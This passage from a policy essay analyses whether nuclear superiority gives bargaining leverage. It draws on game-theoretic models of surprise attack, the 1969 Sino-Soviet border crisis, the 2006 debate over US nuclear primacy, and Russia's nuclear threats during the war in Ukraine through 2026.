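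Successive governments have not settled the question. In 2023 Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States did not need more nuclear weapons than its competitors combined to deter them. At a seminar that September, the former Pentagon official Mark Schneider complained that the administration had announced it would not maintain parity with Russia and China (National Institute for Public Policy, 2024).

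The Trump administration has not published a figure either. In its 2026 National Defense Strategy, it promises to modernise the arsenal and says that the country will never be vulnerable to nuclear blackmail, a new form of the fear behind essential equivalence. Preble and Ruiz report that Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, told senators in March 2026 that the administration did not intend to conduct a nuclear posture review. The 2022 review is therefore still the latest. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all trying to close "perceived" gaps in deterrence, partly by deploying more strategic weapons.

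Appearances probably matter most to allies. The AEI's *To Deter and Assure* argues for an American nuclear posture that would deter enemies and reassure allies in three regions at once, and says that Washington can afford it. Denis Healey, a British defence secretary in the 1960s, used to say that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans took 95 per cent. If he was right, a build-up could be useful even if it had no effect on Moscow or Beijing. But more warheads do little to reassure an ally who doubts that Washington would risk American cities, unless they would greatly reduce the damage to those cities.

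### What kind of belief gives leverage?

The late 1950s are the closest thing to an experiment on this question. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans came to believe that it was far ahead in long-range missiles. Foreign Policy in Focus' *The Mutual Benefits of Exaggerating the Soviet Union's Nuclear Weapons* explains that officials on both sides had reasons to encourage this belief. Soviet leaders wanted to reassure a public worried about weakness, and American officials wanted more money and effort for the arms race. American warnings and Soviet boasts about a large Soviet lead were both false, but each made the other more believable.

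Many Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, so Nikita Khrushchev should have gained leverage. In 1958 he demanded that the Western powers leave West Berlin. They stayed, even after he renewed the demand in 1961, although he did get the Berlin Wall. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the missile gap. Belief in the gap led the United States to spend more on missiles, which was the opposite of what Khrushchev needed.

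Then satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, said publicly that the United States could do as much damage after a Soviet first strike as the Soviets could by striking first. The belief in a Soviet advantage had lasted about four years. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly to make up for the weakness this exposed, so correcting a false belief can also be dangerous.

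A perceived advantage also has to keep mattering to leaders once they fear nuclear war. It's easier to care about throw-weight in a budget hearing than in a crisis. Kennedy, for example, grew more doubtful about superiority during the Cuban crisis, even though the United States really was ahead. In a crisis, leaders' attention seems to shift from comparing arsenals to their own losses. The exception would be a difference large enough to change what those losses mean, such as one that offered a chance of saving most of the country, but that advantage would be real.

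Finally, the target must not be able to correct the belief easily, because a government facing a large concession has a strong reason to check first. Satellites made missile silos easy to count. The quality of a submarine-tracking network, or of an AI system said to find mobile missiles, is much harder to verify, so a false belief about it could last longer. But secrecy also limits the leverage a real advantage can give. If American submarines really could follow the Soviet fleet in the 1970s, as the official who spoke to Long and Green claimed, Washington could not advertise this without teaching Soviet crews to hide better. Such an advantage gives leverage only if the rival suspects it, and the rival will then start looking for a remedy.

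## Does a state that fears being disarmed yield or escalate?

A government that suspects its rival could destroy most of its nuclear weapons may give in, as superiority-brinkmanship theory leads us to expect. It may also try to make the weapons safer, or use them while it still has them. The formula for resolve only compares conceding with running more risk, so it can't tell us which of these a frightened government will choose. These are its main options:

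| Choice | What the state could gain | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Concede | The rival no longer has a reason to attack | The rival makes another demand |
| Wait | The rival may never attack | The rival attacks and destroys most of the weapons |
| Disperse and hide its forces | More weapons survive an attack | The rival thinks the state is getting ready to attack |
| Launch on warning | The missiles leave before the rival's warheads arrive | A false alarm starts a nuclear war |
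| Delegate launch authority | Commanders can retaliate even if the leaders are dead | A commander fires without good reason |
| Strike first | The state uses weapons it might otherwise lose | The rival retaliates with everything it has left |
| Build more | More weapons survive an attack | This takes years, and the rival may attack before then |

Launching on warning is tempting because it is quick and cheap. But Schelling noted in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and that for a given budget, guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely. A state with vulnerable missiles worries most about missing a real attack, so it will tolerate more false alarms. In the magazine article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling argued for forces that could survive an attack because they "do not have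 to go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

Building more missiles can reduce the danger of war, because, as Schelling noticed, a limit on missile numbers could make a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose each missile carries one warhead, each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying an enemy missile, and a state needs 20 surviving missiles to deter its rival. If a treaty limits each side to 50 missiles, only 10 survive a first strike, which is too few to deter. If each side has 200, 40 survive, which is enough.

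### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A state that fears attack may also frighten its rival. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears would reinforce each other. He imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, so either may fire in self-defence.

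Schelling then tried to model this. Each side gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it alone attacks, −0.5 if only the other side attacks, and 0 if both do. Neither has a reason to attack if it expects the other not to. He supposed that each side might attack anyway, through error or irrationality, with a probability that both know.

If each side has the same probability P of attacking by mistake, a side that chooses peace can expect a payoff of (1 − P)², because the cases in which only one side attacks by mistake cancel out. A side that attacks can expect 0.5(1 − P), so peace is better as long as P is below one half. If P is 10 per cent, fear of a mistaken attack adds nothing to the danger. If P is above 50 per cent, both sides attack at once.

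This first model does not produce the gradual spiral that Schelling was looking for, because fear has no effect until it makes war certain. He did allow that people might believe they were in an explosive situation and "respond by exploding".

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, defined a state's *critical risk* in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) as the chance of enemy attack at which it would be indifferent between striking and waiting. The lower the critical risk, the smaller the perceived chance of attack needed to set off a war.

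His example was a proposal to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would add little to American retaliation, since the Soviet Union could destroy them first. But they would make an American first strike more damaging, so American leaders would have more to gain by striking first. Soviet leaders would know this and would have more reason to strike first themselves. Submarines could survive to retaliate without greatly improving an American first strike, so they made a Soviet attack less attractive. Whether an advantage frightens a rival into attacking therefore depends partly on which weapons provide it.

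### When does the weaker state give in?

Ellsberg's states could only strike or wait. Suppose that a state can also concede, which means losing C. It would lose 100 if its rival struck first. If it struck first itself, it would lose 80, whatever its rival intends. If the state believes that its rival will attack with probability p, its expected loss from waiting is 100p. It chooses the option with the smallest expected loss.

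| Believed chance of attack (p) | Cost of waiting | Cost of conceding (C) | Cost of striking first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 30 | 80 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 50 | 30 | 80 | Concede |
| 0.9 | 90 | 90 | 80 | Strike first |

The state strikes only if it thinks the chance of attack is above its critical risk of 80 per cent and it would lose more than 80 by conceding. If it would lose 30, a growing fear of attack makes it concede and never makes it strike. If it would lose 90, the same fear has no effect until the state thinks the chance of attack is above 80 per cent, when it strikes and starts a war. A disarming threat should therefore work well for winning small concessions but be dangerous for winning large ones. Fanlo and Sukin's inferior states that stand firm because backing down would threaten their existence are in the same position as the state that would lose 90.

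Like the brinkmanship game, the model assumes that conceding ends the danger. If the state instead expects a 40 per cent chance of attack even after it concedes, a concession that means a loss of 30 brings the total expected loss to 70, so the state in the second row would rather wait. If the chance of attack is 90 per cent before the concession and 60 per cent after it, waiting and conceding both have an expected loss of 90, and the state strikes first even though the demand is modest. Conceding is better than waiting only if it reduces the expected loss from attack by more than the loss from the concession.

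A state with a disarming capability has trouble offering such a reduction, because it can still disarm its rival after the rival gives in. The weaker state has to rely on the stronger state's promise, which is harder to trust if the concession involves giving up weapons.

The figure of 80 for striking first may be too low for a small nuclear power. If it has 60 warheads and its rival has 3,000, an all-out first strike would barely reduce the damage it suffers, so its loss might be 99 and the critical risk 99 per cent. It would have a better reason to fire one or two weapons to try to frighten its rival into stopping. If it expected to lose 60 on average by doing this, it would do so in the last row. It would also do so at any p above 0.6 if conceding meant losing more than 60.

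Dispersing its forces can help the weaker state avoid both conceding and striking. Suppose the state rates the harm of being attacked at 100 and the harm of conceding at 30. If dispersal cuts the chance of attack from 50 to 20 per cent, the expected harm from refusing the demand falls from 50 to 20, so refusing becomes better than conceding. But if the rival takes the dispersal for preparation to attack, the chance that it attacks may rise.

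### What happened between China and the Soviet Union in 1969?

In 1969 the Soviet Union could probably have destroyed China's nuclear arsenal. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier, and the CIA estimated that it had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers. Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010) gives the fullest account of the crisis. It uses Chinese and Russian sources, although the central archives of both countries remain difficult to access.

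On 2 March, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, an uninhabited river island that both countries claimed, and killed 31 Soviet border guards. Mao Zedong apparently wanted to deter the Soviet Union, which had built up its forces along the border and had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before. Soviet leaders saw the ambush as aggression. The two sides fought on the island again on 15 March, with much larger forces.

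Moscow then began to combine offers of talks with nuclear hints. A Soviet radio broadcast in Mandarin told Chinese listeners that Mao had no rockets capable of carrying nuclear warheads and would lose any contest of strength. When Western newspapers reported this as a nuclear threat, Moscow denied making one.

Zhou Enlai, China's premier, told Mao in April that the Soviets were putting on "an empty show of strength". When Moscow proposed talks that month, Beijing promised a reply and asked the Soviets to "please calm down a little". In May it agreed to talks if Moscow first admitted that the border treaties were unequal, a condition Beijing must have known Moscow would refuse.

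The threat became more convincing over the summer. Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised attacks on Chinese nuclear sites. On 13 August Soviet troops ambushed and killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang, in western China. Soviet officials asked several foreign communist parties how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, and on 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official the same question. American documents published by the National Security Archive (2001) record speculation in Washington about a possible attack. On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters about the Soviet enquiries but did not mention the one to the United States.

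The same day, Beijing set up a group to plan evacuations and told people in the main cities to dig air-raid shelters. On 11 September Zhou met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport and told him that China would treat an attack on its nuclear sites as war and "would fight to the bitter end". The two governments later agreed to start border talks on 20 October.

Agreeing to talks didn't calm the Chinese leaders. They noticed in the minutes of the airport meeting that Kosygin had never ruled out a nuclear strike, and decided that his visit might have been a cover for one. Then Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with KGB connections, wrote in a London newspaper that Soviet nuclear forces were aimed at China's nuclear sites. China tested two nuclear devices within a week, but gave the tests little publicity.

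Lin Biao, the defence minister, feared an attack on 1 October, China's National Day. When none came, the leaders took this as a sign that one was still coming, now around the start of the talks. They worried that the Soviet delegation's plane might be carrying nuclear weapons. Mao left for Wuhan and Lin for Suzhou. On 18 October, without Mao's prior approval, Lin ordered the army to disperse its tanks and aircraft and the missile force to prepare for launch. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) calls this the only time China has put its nuclear forces on full alert.

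Lin insisted that only Mao could approve a launch. But his order covered a type of missile that was not yet operational, so he had put China's nuclear forces on alert without knowing exactly what they included. The Soviet plane landed without incident, and the talks opened two days after the alert.

China yielded and escalated within the same few weeks. It agreed to talk, then went on alert because its leaders didn't believe that talking would end the danger. Mao and Lin expected an attack on a particular day, and a false alarm that day could have been disastrous.

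### Why did China return to the negotiating table?

Gerson calls the crisis a rare success for nuclear compellence, and the CIA drew the same conclusion at the time. The timing supports this view. China put off talks from March to August, while the threats came through radio broadcasts and newspapers. It agreed to talk soon after learning that Moscow had been asking other governments about a strike.

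China may have been planning to talk anyway, since Mao had told Zhou on 22 March to prepare for negotiations and a party congress kept the leadership busy through April. The ambush of 13 August also shocked Mao, who had agreed in July with a report by four marshals that a major war was unlikely. He may have feared a large conventional war as much as a nuclear one. Gerson answers that China began serious war preparations only after Helms spoke, two weeks after the ambush. That timing is reasonable evidence that the enquiries mattered, but not that they would have worked without the fighting.

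An account from the Hoover Institution gives chance a larger role. It says Moscow was seriously considering a nuclear strike, and that the death of the Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh in early September gave the two sides an opportunity to step back, since both supported North Vietnam. It concludes that neither side gained anything meaningful. Ho's funeral helps explain how the meeting came about, because Kosygin used his visit to Hanoi to pass on the invitation, but it explains less well why China accepted after ignoring earlier invitations.

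Gerson finds no evidence that Moscow seriously considered a nuclear strike, and thinks the hints were meant to bring about talks. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet official who defected to the United States, later wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use huge nuclear weapons to end the Chinese threat for good, while Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, warned against it. The two accounts are compatible if some Soviet leaders wanted to attack and the rest wanted only to frighten China.

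The Soviet Union had strong reasons to hold back. Most of its military specialists feared a long war against a country of 700 million people, though not Chinese nuclear retaliation. China's leaders knew the Soviets feared a long war, so they threatened a "people's war" that Soviet troops could not win quickly. A Chinese magazine claimed in 2010 that the United States had also threatened to retaliate against more than 130 Soviet targets, but Gerson finds that the American archives do not support this.

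Preble and Ruiz, who include 1969 among their four crises, conclude that superiority could frighten adversaries but not compel them. That seems slightly too strong, since the Soviet threats probably helped bring China to the table. But the Soviet Union gained very little. China gave up no territory, and the talks dragged on for decades. China also had more reason to improve relations with the United States, and Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

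Superiority-brinkmanship theory has trouble explaining this case. It would expect the Soviet Union to have had great leverage, because the Soviets could probably have destroyed China's nuclear force, but they got only a meeting. Nuclear revolution theory makes no clear prediction, because China did not have a secure second-strike capability. China's best deterrent was its army, which neither theory takes into account.

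### Could the United States have disarmed Russia in 2006?

China's weakness in 1969 was obvious, but in *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) based their claim that the United States was close to nuclear primacy on a calculation about Russia's much larger arsenal. They concluded that an American first strike could conceivably destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China. They published a shorter version, *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, in *Foreign Affairs*.

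Lieber and Press assigned several American warheads to each Russian target and used the weapons' accuracy, power and reliability to estimate how many targets would survive. Adding warheads per target greatly reduces the number of survivors. If each warhead independently has a 75 per cent chance of destroying a silo, a silo has a 1 in 256 chance of surviving four warheads, so a strike on 300 silos with four warheads each would leave about one. They found that the attack still worked when they assumed less accurate or less reliable American weapons, or stronger Russian silos.

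The calculation also assumed a surprise attack, because in normal times most Russian missile submarines were in port and most mobile missiles were in their garrisons, where they were easy targets. It assumed that Russia would fail to launch on warning, which Lieber and Press thought likely because its early-warning network had gaps, notably over the Pacific. Finally, it assumed that warheads would fail independently, since sending four to each silo would help much less if a common fault affected them all.

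The calculation assumes surprise, but in a crisis Russia could send its submarines to sea and its mobile missiles into the countryside. The American advantage would therefore be greatest when the two countries had no dispute to settle. That seems to me the main weakness of the calculation as a guide to bargaining power, though Russia would also be taking the risks described above by dispersing its forces.

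Russian replies mostly disputed how far Russia's nuclear forces had declined. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, said that the argument for American primacy "looks convincing at first" because many people took Russia's decline for granted. The Russian analyst Ivan Safranchuk thought the decline of the arsenal and its early-warning system had been exaggerated, and noted that Russian conservatives also dismissed the idea of American primacy.

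Peter Flory, a Pentagon official, denied in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington was seeking a first-strike capability. Other critics asked what dispute could justify even a small risk of Russian retaliation. Their objection gives strong reason to doubt that a president would order a first strike, but less reason to doubt that Russian leaders might worry about one. Lieber and Press also considered such an attack unlikely, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Study offers sobering analysis of U.S. nuclear dominance*.

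Some readers accepted the calculation and were alarmed by it. Schwarz (2006), in *The Perils of Nuclear Primacy*, warned that nuclear dominance could make the United States much less safe. Blair and Yali (2006), replying to Lieber and Press, noted that Lieber and Press also predicted a more dangerous world. Lieber and Press acknowledged that a rival who feared an American first strike might act rashly and cause the war that primacy should prevent.

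*Professor stirs nuclear discussion* (2006), in the Notre Dame student newspaper The Observer, reports that the article provoked a strong reaction in Russia, including from Vladimir Putin. But Russia does not seem to have become more accommodating. In 2008 it went to war with Georgia, a partner of the United States, and over the following years it modernised its missiles and submarines. The war is a weak test of American leverage because the United States had no treaty commitment to defend Georgia, and it is weaker still if Russian leaders never believed the United States could disarm them.

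### What if nobody means to threaten the nuclear weapons?

A state can also threaten its opponent's nuclear forces unintentionally. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen argued that NATO could damage Soviet nuclear forces during a conventional war, for example by sinking missile submarines or destroying radars that the Soviet Union needed to detect a nuclear attack. Soviet leaders might then conclude that a disarming strike had begun. Posen worried that this could lead to *inadvertent escalation*, meaning nuclear use that neither side had planned.

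Caitlin Talmadge's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) applies this reasoning to China. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would probably attack Chinese air defences, command centres, submarines and missile forces, some of which also support China's nuclear weapons. Talmadge thinks the risk of nuclear escalation depends on both the physical damage and what Chinese leaders infer about American aims.

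The 1969 crisis supports her point about how leaders infer that an attack is coming. China had not lost any nuclear weapons when it went on alert. Its leaders expected an attack because of the wording of some minutes and because no senior officials greeted Kosygin when he landed back in the Soviet Union. A government that was losing submarines would have much stronger reason to fear an attack.

Conceding is also harder here because the rival isn't demanding anything in return for sparing the nuclear forces. The weaker side could end the danger by giving up the conventional war. If that meant losing Taiwan, Chinese leaders might rate the loss at close to the 90 in the last row of the table. American commanders might also see some of the other responses, such as dispersal, as preparations for nuclear use.

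### Does it matter how quickly the state becomes vulnerable?

A state that slowly loses the ability to retaliate has time to respond. Suppose it would lose 100 if attacked and 30 if it conceded, and that by spending 10 on mobile launchers it could cut the chance of attack from 50 to 10 per cent within five years. If it expects no crisis before then, it builds the launchers, because its expected loss is 20, less than the 30 it would lose by conceding. If the crisis is this week, the launchers would not be ready in time, and the state concedes rather than face a 50 per cent chance of losing 100.

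A slow loss of the ability to retaliate should therefore lead a state to build more weapons and make few concessions. The Soviet Union responded this way with protected submarines and mobile missiles, and China's present build-up may be another example. A sudden loss leaves time only for steps that take hours or days, which are mostly concessions or the most dangerous kinds of escalation. It therefore gives the stronger state more leverage than a slow loss does, but also carries more risk of war.

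A state's fear of being disarmed may rise suddenly even when its arsenal has not become more vulnerable. China's arsenal was as vulnerable in March 1969 as in October, but its leaders' estimate of the chance of attack rose sharply in between. A leaked intelligence report could similarly alarm a government that had thought its submarines were safe.

If its rival is building more weapons, the stronger state may also be tempted to press its demands or attack before its advantage shrinks. The rival can see this, which gives it another reason for fear. In the early 1960s American officials asked Moscow about a strike on China's nuclear programme, without success. By 1969 Soviet officials were asking Washington about one. Neither country attacked, and China went on to build missiles that could reach both.

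## What do Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine show?

In 1969 the Soviet Union threatened China, which had only a handful of missiles. Since 2022 Russia has directed its threats at stronger opponents. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but the governments arming it include three nuclear powers, and Russia wants to keep them out of the war.

### From the invasion to the retreat from Kherson

Putin began making nuclear threats before the invasion. On 8 February 2022 he told reporters that Russia could not match NATO's combined strength. But he said it was a leading nuclear power and "superior to many". On 19 February he and Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, attended a widely televised exercise of Russia's strategic forces. When the invasion began on 24 February, he warned that anyone who stood in Russia's way would face consequences "such as they have never seen in their history".

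On 27 February, after the first heavy Western sanctions, Putin ordered his nuclear forces into a "special regime of combat duty", a phrase that puzzled Western analysts. The political scientist Janice Stein found that the order only put more staff in the command centres. In *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023), she dates the order to the eve of the invasion, which would make it part of the original plan rather than a response to sanctions.

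France's foreign minister responded that Putin should remember that NATO was a nuclear alliance too. In March Macron also sent two more missile submarines to sea, so that three of France's four were on patrol. According to Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, Macron did not announce this but meant Russia to notice.

The most dangerous period came that autumn. In September Ukrainian troops broke through near Kharkiv and pressed the Russians around Kherson. On 21 September Putin called up reservists and said Russia would use every weapon it had to defend its territory, adding, "This is not a bluff." Nine days later he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, including land that Ukraine was retaking.

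American intelligence agencies told Joe Biden there was up to a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if its lines collapsed and its hold on Crimea was in doubt. They had also overheard senior Russian commanders discussing when and how they might use a tactical nuclear weapon, though Putin reportedly took no part. Russia's defence minister then accused Ukraine of planning to set off a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material.

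The United States tried to both calm and warn Russia. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, went through Russia's published conditions for nuclear use with his Russian counterpart, Valery Gerasimov. International inspectors visited Ukraine and found no dirty bomb. CIA director William Burns warned the head of Russian foreign intelligence of serious consequences. German chancellor Olaf Scholz persuaded Xi Jinping to publicly oppose nuclear use. American officials also indicated that they planned to answer a tactical nuclear strike with conventional weapons.

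On 27 October Putin said that using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine had no point, "neither political nor military". Two weeks later Russian troops left Kherson, the only regional capital they had captured since the invasion.

### Belarus, Kursk and the 2024 doctrine

In March 2023 Putin announced that he would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and in June he said that the first had arrived. They remained under Russian control. The move added little militarily, because Russia could already strike Poland and the Baltic states from its own territory. It also did not stop the West from arming Ukraine. In May Britain sent Storm Shadow missiles that could reach Crimea, although Russian leaders had said an attack there would "ignite judgment day".

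On 6 August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and occupied several hundred square kilometres. Russian policy at the time allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only when "the very existence of the state" was in jeopardy, and the loss of a border district fell far short of that. Russia took about eight months to drive the Ukrainians out, with help from North Korean troops.

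Putin signed a looser policy on using nuclear weapons on 19 November 2024, two days after reports that Biden had let Ukraine fire longer-range American missiles into Russia. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, highlights two additions. Russia may now use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack that threatens its territorial integrity or that of Belarus, or if it learns that large numbers of aircraft, missiles or drones are crossing its border. The policy also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, which is how Moscow describes the war in Ukraine.

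Ukraine fired American missiles into Russia the same day. On 21 November Russia struck an industrial complex in Dnipro with a new intermediate-range missile. *Escalation Management* (Baev 2024) notes that the missile's multiple warheads suit nuclear strikes better than conventional ones, and that the strike's strategic effect far exceeded its physical effect. Russia warned Washington shortly before launching, so it wanted to alarm Western governments without leading them to mistake the missile for a nuclear one.

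Russia's published conditions for nuclear use were loosest in the early 2000s, when its army was weakest, and became stricter as the army improved. Stein warned in 2023 that the army's poor performance in Ukraine might lead Russia to lower the threshold for nuclear use again. The new doctrine lowered it on paper, but Russia's behaviour since then gives little sign that the real threshold has moved.

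### What has happened since?

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in lorries to attack air bases deep inside Russia, destroying or damaging bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. As Stein reads it, Russian doctrine clearly treats only a few things as threats to the state's existence, and an attack on nuclear forces is one of them. Russia retaliated with conventional missiles and drones.

In August 2025 Donald Trump said he had moved two submarines in response to remarks by Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council. In October Trump declined to give Ukraine Tomahawk cruise missiles. Putin had said that supplying them would mean a new stage of escalation. Later that month Russia announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo.

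The next prominent warning came on 28 September 2026, when Moscow sent NATO a note about Kaliningrad, a Russian region between Poland and Lithuania. Reuters reported that Russia was ready to use nuclear weapons if NATO tried to cut the region off, but the Russian magazine *Profile* says the note referred to using the whole arsenal and made no direct nuclear threat. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said he did not take the warning "too seriously", according to *Rutte on Russia's nuclear threats* (2026). On 1 October, the Ukrainian site Irtafax reports, Putin said that Russia would consider all its weapons if anyone directly attacked its territory, including Kaliningrad. In a speech the same day, he warned that escalation could lead to "a fatal point of no return", according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment and Warns of Risk* (2026).

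At their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to the Bulgarian site Vesti. On 23 November, Medvedev published an article saying that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia could consider a nuclear strike. But NDTV Profit's *Russia's Nuclear Warning* (2026) reports that he also saw no direct need for one so far.

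Later that week Jared Kushner, Trump's envoy, said that Putin had "agreed not to use nuclear weapons" in Ukraine, as quoted in Meduza's *Jared Kushner says Putin has shown 'restraint' in Ukraine* (2026). Neither government has published such a commitment. On 27 November Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called Russia's nuclear forces a reliable guarantee of the country's security in a very hostile environment.

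### Which of these were nuclear threats?

Voice of America, the US government broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between the invasion and December 2024. Perkovich counts one serious threat, in September and October 2022. He separates *allusions*, which remind people of nuclear weapons without threatening to use them soon, from *expressed threats*. He also separates *gestures*, which are meant to be noticed, from *preparations* to use the weapons.

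He suggests four questions for judging words. The table applies them to three statements.

| Question | Putin, February 2022 | Putin, September 2022 | Medvedev, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the leader who can order a launch say it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did it make a clear demand? | Partly: stay out | Partly: leave "our" territory alone | Partly: do not give Ukraine nuclear weapons |
| Had Russia suffered losses that met its stated criteria? | No | Arguably, by Putin's new wording | Medvedev said so |
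| Did Russia have to act at once? | No | Possibly, as its lines broke | No |

Perkovich rates Russia's February 2022 threat as an allusion with a gesture and its autumn 2022 threats as urgent. Judged by the same questions, Medvedev's article is an allusion.

For actions, he asks whether they are secret, very hard to detect, and rare, whether they involve nuclear weapons, and whether they make more sense as preparation for an attack than as protection for the forces. A televised exercise scores low because it is meant to be seen. A state that meant to fire would try to hide its preparations, so its most dangerous actions would be poor tools for bargaining unless the other side's spies found them.

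That makes the autumn of 2022 hard to interpret. The intercepted conversations alarmed Washington because they seemed private, but the commanders may have expected the Americans to be listening. Stein concludes that we can't tell from the available evidence whether the commanders were raising the risk on purpose. Outsiders also can't check the judgment of "urgent", because governments have not described the intelligence behind it. Perkovich has heard only vague hints that it included activity around tactical weapons. He also notes that NATO leaders had a reason to play down Russian threats, since they wanted voters to feel safe supporting Ukraine.

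### What did Russia prevent?

Russia's nuclear arsenal probably kept NATO from fighting in Ukraine. Biden said in 2022 that he would not send troops or attack Russian forces unless Russia attacked the United States or its allies. He rejected a no-fly zone because American and Russian pilots might have shot at each other. Milley said he thought about managing escalation every day because Russia could "destroy humanity".

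Russia's nuclear weapons probably did more than its threats to keep the United States out of the war. Avoiding war with Russia was already one of Biden's three priorities in October 2021, months before Putin's first warning. Biden might have stayed out even if Russia had no nuclear weapons, since the United States had no defense treaty with Ukraine and had just left Afghanistan. But the United States had no defense treaty with Kuwait in 1990 either, and it still fought Iraq to free Kuwait.

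NATO also deterred Russia. Russia has not attacked the supply convoys on NATO territory, although destroying them would have helped its army more than most of its strikes on Ukrainian cities. Stein attributes this restraint partly to Russia's weaker conventional forces and partly to NATO's promise not to fight unless attacked.

### What did it only delay?

Western governments refused several kinds of help and later agreed to them:

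| Help for Ukraine | Early refusal | Change of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Western tanks | Scholz cites the risk of nuclear war, April 2022 | Britain, Germany and the United States agree, January 2023 |
| Longer-range American missiles (ATACMS) | Jake Sullivan cites the danger of a third world war, July 2022 | First missiles arrive, October 2023 |
| F-16 fighters | Biden says no, January 2023 | Training approved May 2023, aircraft arrive summer 2024 |
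| Firing American weapons into Russia | Biden rules it out, 2022 | Allowed near Kharkiv in May 2024, with longer-range missiles in November 2024 |

The officials' statements are good evidence that fear of escalation caused some of the delay. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, has said that even before the invasion Washington held back to avoid giving Putin a pretext. In *The Failure of 'Escalation Management'*, Solodkyy (2024) argues from Kyiv that such fears deepened and prolonged the war.

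Fear of escalation was only one cause of the delays in Western aid. Ukraine was using up shells and missiles faster than Western factories could replace them, and crews needed months of training. In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended weapons deliveries and intelligence sharing for about a week to push Ukraine towards a ceasefire, not because of a Russian threat. Nobody has separated these causes well enough to say how many months of delay Putin's warnings caused.

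### What did it fail to stop?

Russia failed to stop arms supplies to Ukraine, Western sanctions, attacks on Crimea, strikes on Russian soil or the Kursk incursion. In September 2026 Rutte said that Ukraine was striking deep inside Russia, though according to Hürriyet Daily News' *NATO tells Russia to stop nuclear threats, Rutte says*, he also reported a serious shortage of air-defence missiles. The Institute for the Study of War concludes that years of Ukrainian strikes and ground operations inside Russia have not made Russian nuclear use more likely.

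That judgement is reasonable, but it rests on what Russia has done so far. Suppose Western officials first saw an even chance that Russia's red lines were real, and thought that if they were, each new step had a one-in-five chance of provoking a nuclear reply. After ten steps without a reply, they should lower the chance that the lines are real to about 10 per cent. But if Russia would use nuclear weapons only when its army was collapsing, ten steps taken while its front was holding give almost no evidence of whether it would use them.

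### Why did the threats work only in part?

Stein attributes the pattern to Western "learning by doing". Governments sent a new weapon, waited for Russia's reaction, and went a step further if Russia did nothing beyond the battlefield in Ukraine. She argues that Putin's threats were weak because he never gave up any control, as a threat that leaves something to chance requires. She warns that success can make leaders overconfident, and quotes Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, who said that a government moving in small steps will probably not know when it has crossed the line.

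Critics think the steps were too small. Herd (2025) argues that carefully limited aid has become riskier than full support, because a quicker Russian defeat would make a controlled change of power in Moscow more likely. That could be right, but American intelligence thought Russia was most likely to use nuclear weapons if it was being defeated quickly. Stein replies to similar critics that they have almost no evidence about what Putin would do.

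Unequal stakes explain the broad limits of the war well, since each side held back where the other cared more. Echevarria (2025) says in *Weaponizing Risk* that Russia had stronger interests in Ukraine than NATO did, and that NATO's responsible caution helped Russia deter it. We don't have to infer those stakes from the outcome, because Barack Obama said in 2016 that Ukraine was a core interest for Russia but not for the United States. The United States did have a treaty duty to defend Poland, and Russia did not attack the convoys there.

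Under Kroenig's theory, rough parity between the American and Russian arsenals would also leave the outcome to the stakes.

NATO's conventional strength let Washington threaten severe non-nuclear punishment. CIDP, a defence policy centre at Queen's University in Canada, argues that two Russian attempts at brinkmanship mostly failed because the allies were firm but tried to lower tensions. China and India mattered too, since Russia depends on their trade. Putin and Lukashenko have both cited international condemnation when explaining why Russia was not making nuclear threats.

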